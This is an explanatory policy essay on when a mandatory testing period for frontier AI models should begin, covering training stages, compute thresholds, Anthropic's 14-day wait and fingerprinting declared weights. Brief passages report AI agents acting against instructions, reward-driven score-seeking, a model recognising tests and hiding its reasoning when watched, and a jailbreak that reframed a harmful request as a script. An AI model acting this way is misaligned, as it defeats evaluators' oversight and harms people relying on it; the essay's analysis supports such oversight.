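# When a mandatory testing period for frontier AI models should begin

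## The stages before release and the idea of a minimum testing period

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. The developer's own staff do much of this work. Outside evaluators, including government institutes and non-profit groups, do some of it but depend on the developer for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing before release still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation in July 2026.

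A minimum testing period is a proposed rule that would forbid a developer to release a frontier model until testing had lasted a set number of days. Developers build a model over months, and no single day marks its completion, so anyone drafting the rule has to choose the day on which counting begins. The possible starting days come from the steps developers take to make a model and bring it to market.

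### Training

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any input. Before training, the weights are random. In base training, also called pretraining, a computer program has the model predict, piece by piece, what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and is usually the longest part of training.

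The result is a base model. It holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering requests, so a question typed into it may produce a list of further questions. OpenAI's staff first used GPT-4, released in March 2023, in this form. Steven Adler, who led the early work on deploying it, recalled on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that the base model was so hard to direct that people wondered whether making models larger had stopped improving them. Testers usually used a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and that version impressed Adler and frightened him a little. An evaluator who had tried only the base model could have badly underrated GPT-4.

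Many developers then add a stage called intermediate training, or mid-training. The model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller and more carefully selected collection of mathematics, computer code, scientific writing and long documents. Because only the data differ, the boundary with base training depends partly on what developers call each stage. One company may treat mid-training as the end of base training, and another may treat it as a new stage. A rule that counts the testing period from "the end of base training" therefore has to specify whether base training includes mid-training.

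Post-training covers everything after that. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, and each attempt is scored by a person, another model or an automatic check. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also make the model more capable, for instance at solving multi-step problems or using other software.

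How much ability a model gains after base training affects the choice of a start event, the event that begins the testing period. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumes that larger base training runs are the main source of new capability. It says this assumption held for several years until recent events undermined it. One of its examples is the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to decide which models it covers. A testing period that began when base training ended would rest on the same assumption. If a model gains much of its ability later, part of the period would pass before that ability existed.

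Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. They protect against hardware failure and let engineers compare versions. Each checkpoint can be run and tested, so on any given date "the model" may refer to dozens of slightly different files. At some point the developer chooses one of them, together with its safeguards, as the release candidate. This is a business decision, and nothing in the file itself distinguishes a release candidate from the checkpoint saved the day before.

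### Safeguards, internal use and release

Some safeguards are part of the weights, because post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, by screening questions and answers or monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. A developer can change these outer safeguards without touching the weights, up to the day of release and afterwards. Adler recalled that in the days of GPT-3, OpenAI left customers to add their own content filters. Later it built more of the safe behaviour into the models.

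Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must test a model both before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, and afterwards, to learn whether the safeguards work. They found that most companies reported only one of the two results. In their case study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had high dangerous capabilities and also complied readily with harmful requests, so reporting only one result would have left out half of the problem.

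The tests also become possible at different times. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Adler spoke, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and the first version he received refused nothing. OpenAI later supplied versions with safeguards. One of them declined to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but it no longer refused when testers wrote the same question as a script between a human and an AI. Months of testing the earlier version could have revealed a lot about the model's capabilities, but not this weakness, because the safeguard did not yet exist.

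Developers' staff often use a model to write code, analyse data or help with research before its public release. This internal deployment differs from testing because people rely on the model's output, and a rule about public release does not cover it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, addresses this gap. It recommends tests earlier in development, forecasts of future models' capabilities, and internal monitoring and security, rather than more testing before release. METR holds that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company.

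Release also happens in steps. In a limited release, the developer gives a model to selected customers or partners. Labenz first encountered GPT-4 in a customer preview of this kind, then asked whether OpenAI had a safety review and joined it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that a 2026 US order calls for developers to voluntarily let the government see certain models up to 30 days before they go to "other trusted partners". In a general release, which comes next, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, or can download the weights. Laws differ on which of these acts counts as release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies.

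### Stages that overlap or repeat

In practice, these stages are less orderly than textbooks suggest. Engineers can post-train a checkpoint from the middle of base training to get an early idea of how the finished model will behave. Several teams may post-train separate copies of one base model and later combine or discard the results. One base model can also be used for several products that come out months apart. The last of these may come out a year or more after base training ends, so a testing period that began at the end of base training would have expired long before that product existed.

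Post-training and testing alternate. If evaluators find that a checkpoint gives dangerous advice, the developer trains it further and sends them a new checkpoint, whose behaviour may have changed in other ways too. Meanwhile, a different team builds the filters, and staff elsewhere in the company may already be using an early version for their daily work.

Outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o began before training had finished and ended about six weeks after the model's public launch on 13 May 2024. OpenAI describes giving testers various snapshots of the model "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity" from early March to late June. The passage is quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's collection of statements on testing from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside their models. An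 AI model did the research for the collection and a person spot-checked it, so it is less reliable than the documents themselves. Testing on snapshots, or checkpoints, remains common. In April 2026, for example, the group SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for biological risks.

Developers also update models after release, and they hope to build systems that keep learning from their work. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that present safety evaluations suit systems whose training finishes before deployment. A model that kept learning in use could change so much that its original test results no longer applied. Its training would never end, so a rule that started the testing period at "the end of all training" would either forbid its release permanently or need a different definition of training.

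### How the proposal arose

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 underwent six months of testing, while testers of o3, a new model for multi-step reasoning, had only days. Goldbach (2025), in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, repeats the sources' account that some o3 testers had less than a week, that the tests had become less thorough, and that competition with Meta, Google and xAI was the cause. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

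OpenAI disputed the conclusion but agreed that testing had become shorter, which it attributed to automated tests and other efficiencies. It said that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, spoke of "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Fewer days need not mean less testing if software can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month. But automation is a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester's recollection of discoveries two months in, because automated tests check for problems their designers already had in mind, and those discoveries suggest that people were still learning where to look. The recollection comes from one anonymous person and concerns a model that was unfamiliar to everyone at the time, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of days.

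The figures of six months and less than a week are also hard to compare directly. The shorter figure applied only to some testers; METR described its work on o3 and the related o4-mini as lasting three weeks. The article also did not specify when GPT-4's six months began. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Counting from the end of base training, or from the day each tester first had access, could give a different total.

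The Financial Times's second complaint was that OpenAI had run some of the tests on earlier checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. A longer testing period would not resolve this disagreement, because a developer could test a checkpoint for six months and then release a different model.

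On 16 April 2025, days after the article appeared, Steven Adler, by then a former OpenAI safety researcher, published a post titled "A 'minimum testing period' for frontier AI". He gave his motive in the subtitle: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind."

Adler explained on The Cognitive Revolution that a company that takes its time over safety tests today puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals are hurrying or it fears they are. Each developer might prefer that everyone test for longer, but it loses customers if it waits alone. A minimum testing period that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage. Adler had seen similar pressure at OpenAI. When a competitor began to allow some use of its models without a particular guardrail, that counted as a reason for OpenAI to allow it too, on the argument that the extra harm would be small. His example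 concerns rules for customers rather than the length of tests, but the incentive is the same.

Two weeks after the first post, Adler responded in *Don't rely on a race to the top* to people who expect competition alone to raise standards. Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can push others to follow by making safety a selling point. Adler agreed that this sometimes works, but objected that it is slow and leaves some companies out. Meta, for example, published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He thinks pressure on the leaders must be combined with minimum practices for every company.

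On the podcast he made modest claims for the testing period and did not say how many days it should last. He called it "far from a panacea", said that much remained to be worked out, and allowed that other ideas might be better. Besides time, he wanted minimums to cover the number of people working on the tests, the computing power available to them, the threats they examine and the methods they use. These requirements partly answer the objection that a developer could wait out the required days and do very little testing. A waiting period alone guarantees only the opportunity to test, so further requirements are needed to ensure that developers use it well.

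He also described an alternative for those who find a fixed period too crude, in which companies decide how long to test but are liable if they behave unreasonably and a catastrophe follows. California's SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI opposed, took roughly that approach. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to put a safety plan on record. A company could have faced liability if it behaved unreasonably, for instance by departing from its plan, and later caused a catastrophe. Liability leaves companies more room for judgement than a fixed period, but it does less to stop them racing each other. A company that expects its rivals to gamble on avoiding a disaster still has a reason to hurry, whereas a common waiting period delays them all equally.

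One of Adler's worries was that a waiting period might delay when outsiders learn of a powerful model while the developer is already using it for sensitive work. He proposed distinguishing the day a company has a new leading model from the day it starts using that model for anything other than testing, and requiring meaningful tests between the two. On this view, a rule that requires testing only before public release sets the deadline too late.

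Complaints about testing time continued after the episode that prompted them. In July 2026 Axios quoted an interviewee who said that short testing windows, among other problems, arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, an evaluator who needs another two weeks is in a weak position to demand them, and a legal minimum would spare evaluators from having to argue for the time.

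### The three parts of the rule

A minimum testing period has a start event, a length and an end event. The end event is what the developer may not do until the period is over. It is usually general release, though a drafter could choose limited release or internal deployment instead.

Let S be the date of the start event, L the length of the testing period in days, and R the developer's planned release date. The earliest lawful release date is S + L. The rule delays release only if this date falls after R, and the delay is the difference between the two. Even a long testing period causes no delay if S + L falls on or before R.

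An example shows how much depends on S. Suppose a developer completes base training on 1 March. The first checkpoint worth testing is ready on 10 April. The weights are final on 1 May, evaluators get access on 6 May, and the developer plans a general release on 20 May. The law sets a 30-day testing period.

| Start event | Date | Earliest release | Effect on the 20 May plan | Days evaluators have before release |
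|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training ends | 1 March | 31 March | none | 14 |
| First usable checkpoint | 10 April | 10 May | none | 14 |
| Weights are final | 1 May | 31 May | 11 days' delay | 25 |
| Evaluators get access | 6 May | 5 June | 16 days' delay | 30 |

Depending on when it starts, the same 30-day period therefore either leaves the developer's plans unchanged or delays release by more than two weeks. If it starts at the end of base training, it expires ten days before anyone has a usable checkpoint to test. If it starts at the first usable checkpoint, it expires when evaluators have had the model for four days. In both cases the developer releases on 20 May as planned, and evaluators get the same 14 days they would have had without any law. The period delays release only if it starts when the weights are final or when evaluators get access, and only the second gives evaluators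 the full 30 days.

In principle, a longer testing period can make up for an early start event. To hold this model back until 31 May, a rule would need a period of 91 days if it counted from the end of base training, or 51 days if it counted from the first usable checkpoint. A 90-day period from the end of base training would allow this model's release a day sooner than a 30-day period from final weights, despite being three times as long. Legislators could not rely on a single longer period, because the gap between base training and release varies from one model to the next. A 91-day period from the end of base training would delay a model with a short post-training stage by months, but would have no effect on one whose developer spent half a year on post-training.

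A drafter can also require that testing begin a set number of days before the planned release. For a release on 20 May, a 30-day period would begin on 20 April. The weights would not be final for another 11 days, but the developer could keep its launch date by giving evaluators the 10 April checkpoint or a newer one. Evaluators would spend the first 16 days on that earlier version and the last 14, from 6 May, on the final weights. How useful the first 16 days are depends on how much the developer changes the model between the two versions.

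## Starting the clock when base training ends

A long testing period delays release less if it starts when base training ends, because most of it runs while the developer is still working on the model. In the example above, a 90-day period starting then would have delayed the planned release by 10 days, whereas starting it at final weights would have delayed the release by 71 days, to 30 July. A legislator who wants months of testing but fears holding up products therefore has a reason to start the clock early.

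How evaluators can use those weeks matters more than how many there are. No usable checkpoint existed until 10 April, so the first 40 of the 90 days would have gone to preparation unless the developer had given evaluators a quickly fine-tuned base model. Preparation is still useful, because good tests for biological or cyber risks take time to write and few people can run them. Early findings can also change the product. If evaluators learn in March that a model knows a great deal about modifying viruses, the developer can design its refusal training and filters to account for this. If they learned it in the week before launch, the developer would have to weigh making those changes against keeping to an announced date.

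Developers already know something about a model's strength by the end of base training, because they track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could ask for that forecast then and use it to decide how much testing the model needs.

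The argument has also gained some force since 2025, when *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* criticised regulators for relying on base training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's newly published loss figures as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Since GPT-5.3, however, the base models have improved quickly. METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The measured capabilities of finished models have not sped up to match, for reasons researchers disagree about, so a better base model does not translate directly into an equally better product.

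Base training is also hard to hide, which is another reason to start the clock when it ends. A run of that size leaves logs, checkpoints and bills for computing time.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 1047 starts a waiting period when base training ends. The Act comes close, in that an event during training can trigger a duty to notify the authorities. Adler's marker, the day a company has a new leading model, could fall at the end of base training or months later.

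### Which day counts as the end

A rule that starts the clock when base training ends would have to count from the last training step the developer actually ran, rather than the last one scheduled. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after a batch of predictions. Engineers usually plan the number of steps before a run begins and make the adjustments smaller towards the end, so the run's settings show the intended finishing point. Those settings are useful evidence of when training should have ended, but engineers may stop early if progress slows, or extend a run that is going well. Developers can also add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run, as the research group Epoch AI points out, and that brings the finishing date forward.

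A drafter could instead start the clock at the final base checkpoint, the saved file from which post-training begins. Evaluators can run this checkpoint, but the developer can identify it as final only in hindsight. If one team begins post-training from a checkpoint saved in February while another continues base training until April, each has its own "final" base checkpoint, and the developer may not yet know which product it will release.

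The remaining option is the moment when the total computation used for training passes a legal threshold. Engineers can estimate the total with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses to process each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces it trains on. A model that uses 400 billion weights for each piece and trains on 20 trillion pieces would need about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations for base training. It would pass 10²⁵ operations after roughly 4.2 trillion pieces, about a fifth of the way through, which is day 21 of a 100-day run at a steady rate.

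Now suppose the developer follows the planned run with 20 more days of training on selected mathematics and code, and treats this as part of base training. Assume for simplicity that the extra stage adds too little computation to change the total much. A 30-day testing period would then end on very different days.

| Start event | Day it occurs | Day a 30-day period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation passes 10²⁵ | 21 | 51 |
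| Last step of the planned run | 100 | 130 |
| Final base checkpoint, after the extra stage | 120 | 150 |
| Total computation passes 10²⁶ | never | never |

With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the period ends when the planned run is only half finished. The point at which a run crosses the threshold is easy to calculate, but no stage of training ends there, and the gap between that point and the end of the run grows as runs get bigger and longer. Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. A nine-month run using 10²⁷ operations at a steady rate would pass 10²⁵ on its third day and 10²⁶ before the end of the first month.

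### The notification duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters more in practice. In the example, the developer planned a run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it knew before day 1 that the model would pass the threshold, and its notice is due earlier than day 35, which is two weeks after the crossing. The Act's preamble justifies early notice on the grounds that developers allocate computing power in advance and can tell before training is complete whether a model will qualify.

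The preamble also counts computation beyond base training towards the total, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (computer-generated training material). A model whose base training used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore cross the threshold during post-training. Some models cross it near the start of base training and others after base training ends, so the date of crossing is a poor substitute for the end date.

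Notification sets deadlines for companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, but it does not start a compulsory wait. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must confirm its safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must also specify when the developer will run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, during a model's life. The developer may tie these to dates, amounts of training computation, development milestones or changes in who can use the model.

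A signatory could therefore schedule a round of tests for the end of base training. The Code would then require those tests, and a full assessment of systemic risk before the model goes on the market, but not a fixed number of days between base training and release. The EU uses events in training to make sure that certain work happens, but mostly lets the developer decide how long it takes.

A compute threshold is a better trigger for notification than for a testing period. Early notice gives the authorities time to prepare, and it does little harm if the duty to notify arises before a model can do anything interesting. A testing period that starts equally early uses up days that evaluators need later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends that regulators use compute to detect models that may be risky, require notification, and then rely on evaluations and risk assessments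 to decide what precautions are appropriate.

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of computation. If they do not, the 10²⁵ threshold is administrative. It may still be a sensible way to choose which developers have extra duties, but evaluators have no more reason to begin work on the day a model crosses it than on the day before.

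### Models that stay below 10²⁶

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, sets a higher threshold than the EU, defining a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year fell below that number. Radar Digital reports that they included some that set new performance records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that "in many cases they used considerably less" and says the figure includes post-training.

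A testing period that began at 10²⁶ operations would never start for these models, so the developer could release them immediately, however capable they were, unless the law covered them in some other way. Counting post-training towards the total would not change this, because the figures Anthropic disclosed already include it.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement, which covers only "most" models, is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the trigger would still catch those two. But Anthropic says that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier, so the trigger would miss models that a testing period is supposed to cover.

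Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors, although outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic is more efficient while other companies keep their figures secret.

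Legislators would have to reduce even the lower threshold repeatedly to keep covering models of the same ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Epoch AI's analysis of training times used a slower estimate of threefold a year, at which the same drop would take just over two years.

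Lowering the threshold creates a second difficulty if crossing it also starts the testing period. In the 100-day example, a threshold of 10²⁶ never starts the period, while a threshold of 10²⁵ starts it 79 days before the planned run ends. Each reduction brings in more models but starts the period earlier in the training of those already covered. A drafter can avoid this by using computation or measured capability to decide which models the rule covers, and a later event to start the period.

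OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development. A limit based on loss would avoid part of the ageing problem, because more efficient training lowers the loss even when the amount of computation stays the same. But a testing rule based on loss alone could have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3.

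### Resumed training and shared base models

Base training can end more than once, which complicates a rule that starts the clock when it ends. Developers can return to an old checkpoint and train it on more text, for instance to add recent information. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this between releases, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is an earlier Fable model with further pretraining. He infers this from the published loss curves and his own estimates of the companies' computing costs, so his claims about these models are speculative.

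If the law started the testing period the first time base training ended, a developer could stop briefly, record the date and resume training. The 30 or 90 days would then run while the model continued to improve. This could happen without bad faith, because engineers have ordinary reasons to pause a run and to call what follows mid-training.

A stricter rule could trace the release candidate back through its earlier checkpoints and start the clock on the last day any of them underwent base training. Resuming the run would then move the start date later, which removes the advantage of an artificial pause. The law would still need to say whether mid-training counts as base training and how to treat a model that combines weights from several branches. The more of this later work the definition includes, the closer the start date moves to the end of all training, which reduces the benefit of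 starting early.

Shared base models are harder to deal with, because the developer may really have finished base training. Kaplan's figures suggest how long one base model, or several very similar ones, can remain in use. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Their scores on Anthropic's index were 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. If all three shared a base model, most of that rise must have come from later training. Near-identical loss does not prove that they did, since two separately trained models can predict text equally well.

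If OpenAI did build all three on one base, that base existed before GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024. Even a 180-day testing period starting on launch day would have ended on 9 November 2024, five months before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It would not have protected o3's testers, some of whom had less than a week to test the model. OpenAI also planned to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it withheld in 2026 after safety tests.

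Even a one-year period would probably have ended before o3 appeared. Outside testers were already using snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, so its base training had probably ended by then. A period long enough to cover o3 would have had to last more than 13 months, and GPT-4o's release would have been held back for that long after its base training ended. The law could instead start a new period for each substantially different product. That would cover later releases, but the start date would then depend on how much the developer had changed the model since base training, rather than on when base training ended.

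## Starting the clock when all training is complete

A testing period that starts when all training is complete gives each product its own start date, even if several products share a base model. Under a 30-day rule, OpenAI could not have released o3 less than 30 days after finishing its weights, regardless of what had happened to GPT-4o a year earlier. Evaluators also test the weights that customers will use, so they don't have to estimate how a checkpoint from March will behave after two more months of training. This can avoid disputes like the one over OpenAI's checkpoints in 2025.

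This matters most if dangerous behaviour appears late in training, and events in 2026 suggest that it can. Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, had taken real-world actions against instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies traced the problem partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as score-seeking rather than a long-term scheme. Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a model to chase scores, and tests on a base model would probably have missed this habit.

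Evaluators who have the final weights still have to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that one of OpenAI's Astra models could recognise a test about half the time. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Extra days might have helped them design less recognisable tests, but changing when the testing period starts cannot fix a test that the model recognises.

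### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's proposal for a law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a waiting period that starts when training is complete. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News also counts the 14 days from the completion of training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* explains that work on security, safety and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

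Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers. They could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities for research on more capable successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend that period, and safety work would again be exempt, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that the company may lengthen and has not promised to keep.

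Both rules delay a developer's internal use of a model for research meant to make later models more capable. They don't delay release, so a developer could sell a model the day after completing it and still comply. Its customers could then use the model for AI research that the developer's own staff had to postpone. Amodei separately proposes giving regulators the power to block release. Anthropic's recent pause in the general release of new frontier models is also a separate measure.

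The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. He concedes that AI cannot yet build its successors alone. A longer version of the same Reuters report, in The Straits Times, includes his argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. The delay also gives researchers time to study the model, as a testing period would. Anthropic's rule creates the interval that Adler wanted between having a new model and using it, but only for one kind of use, and it prescribes no tests for that interval.

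The difference between waiting 14 days and waiting 60 or more is large at the current pace of development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If a developer completed covered models at that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time before its successor was complete. With a 60-day wait, the successor would always be complete before the model could be used for that research.

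METR's study of Anthropic gives some support for such a wait. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

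Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, discussed the study before Amodei's essay appeared. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but warns against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. He points out that developers have long used AI that way, with people directing the work. His objection has some force against a 60-to-90-day wait, which would also stop researchers from using the new model as a closely supervised assistant, but less against a 14-day wait, during which they can continue with the previous model with little disruption.

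### Which models and which uses the wait covers

Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, while Amodei's legal version would apply to those with significantly greater capabilities. A model that narrowly beats its predecessor could meet only the first condition. Under either rule, the developer learns whether the wait applies only after measuring the finished model, when the waiting period has already started. A cautious rule would treat every new candidate as covered until tests showed otherwise.

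A statute would also have to define the frontier. If it means the best model anywhere, a company that trails its rivals could train a model much better than its previous one and start using it for research at once. If it means the developer's own best model, the rule would cover that new model, but it would also delay companies whose models are far from the most dangerous.

The legal version could also miss a large gain made in small steps. Suppose that "significantly greater" means a gain of five points on some index of capability, and that after one model goes through a waiting period, its developer produces four more, each two points better than the last. None of the four triggers a wait, although the fourth is eight points above the model that went through one. Measuring each gain from the last model that went through a waiting period would fix this, because the third new model, at six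 points, would trigger a wait.

Read literally, a ban on research use "for 14 days after training" does not cover a strong checkpoint from the week before training ends. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to use this gap, but a law that had to bind less willing companies should close it by banning research use "until 14 days after training is complete."

The exemption for safety work is harder to draft. Research on getting a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both safer and better at writing code. In Anthropic's experiment, the company decides whether such a project is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company checks that decision or the 14-day period.

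### Declaring a model complete

A file of weights doesn't show whether the model's training is complete, so the law would have to create a marker. The simplest is a signed declaration in which a named company officer identifies the model, states that its training is complete and accepts a penalty if the statement is false.

Opinions differ on how much such documents are worth. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard for companies to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. Tech Trenches is at least as suspicious of Anthropic, but accepts the company's claim that it postponed its next training run, because the claim appears in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A declaration that training ended on a certain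 day is more like that statement than like a risk report, because it makes one factual claim that logs or a former employee could contradict.

The declaration also has to identify the exact weights, which a developer can do with a cryptographic hash function. This is a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, usually written as 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one weight produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer can give it to a regulator without exposing the model to theft.

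A frontier model is stored in many files. The developer would calculate a fingerprint for each file, list the fingerprints in a fixed order and run the function again on that list to get one fingerprint for the whole model. It would include this fingerprint in the declaration, and the regulator would record the date it received the declaration. Before release, an inspector would repeat the calculation on the weights loaded onto the company's servers and compare the two fingerprints.

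This procedure prevents backdating, the most obvious way to cheat. A developer in a hurry gains by claiming that training ended earlier than it did, but it cannot calculate the fingerprint of weights that do not yet exist. Declaring an unfinished checkpoint does not help either, as long as the law lets developers release only the weights they have declared. The regulator then only has to check that the weights on the servers have been on record for 30 days, and does not need to work out when training ended.

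A bar on further training can therefore be narrow. A ban on training any copy of the declared weights would stop engineers from starting on the next product and evaluators from fine-tuning a copy to see what the model can do when it no longer refuses requests. A rule about release only needs to forbid the developer to ship a retrained copy under the old declaration. A rule like Anthropic's needs more, because staff could use the model for research at any time during the 14 days. Checking one file on one day would not reveal this, so someone would have to keep records of which jobs ran on which weights.

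Even when everyone is honest, the fingerprint cannot show that the developer has stopped training, since the developer may still be training another copy on other machines. It also cannot measure how different two models are. Developers often round a model's weights to less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint entirely but may barely affect the model's answers. They can handle this by declaring the rounded version too and giving it to evaluators.

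The opposite case is more dangerous, because a developer can change what a model does without changing its weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that capabilities and risks come increasingly from scaffolding, the software and hardware around a model, and from the computing power used to run it. A developer could connect a declared model to new tools, or let it work on each problem for ten times as long, and the fingerprint would still match.

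### Parallel candidates, merged weights and late safeguards

Developers often train several candidates in parallel and choose between them late. If the law let a company declare any number of candidates, the company could declare a new checkpoint every day. After the first month, it would always have checkpoints declared at least 30 days earlier, and it could release whichever of those performed best. Evaluators would not know which of the dozens to test. Even with only three candidates, evaluators who split a 30-day period equally would have ten days for each. The law could cap the number of declared candidates, or start the period only when the developer names a single release candidate.

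Engineers can merge two checkpoints by averaging their weights, and the merged model sometimes performs better than either. Merging involves no training, so a rule that counted from the last training step would start the testing period before the merged model existed.

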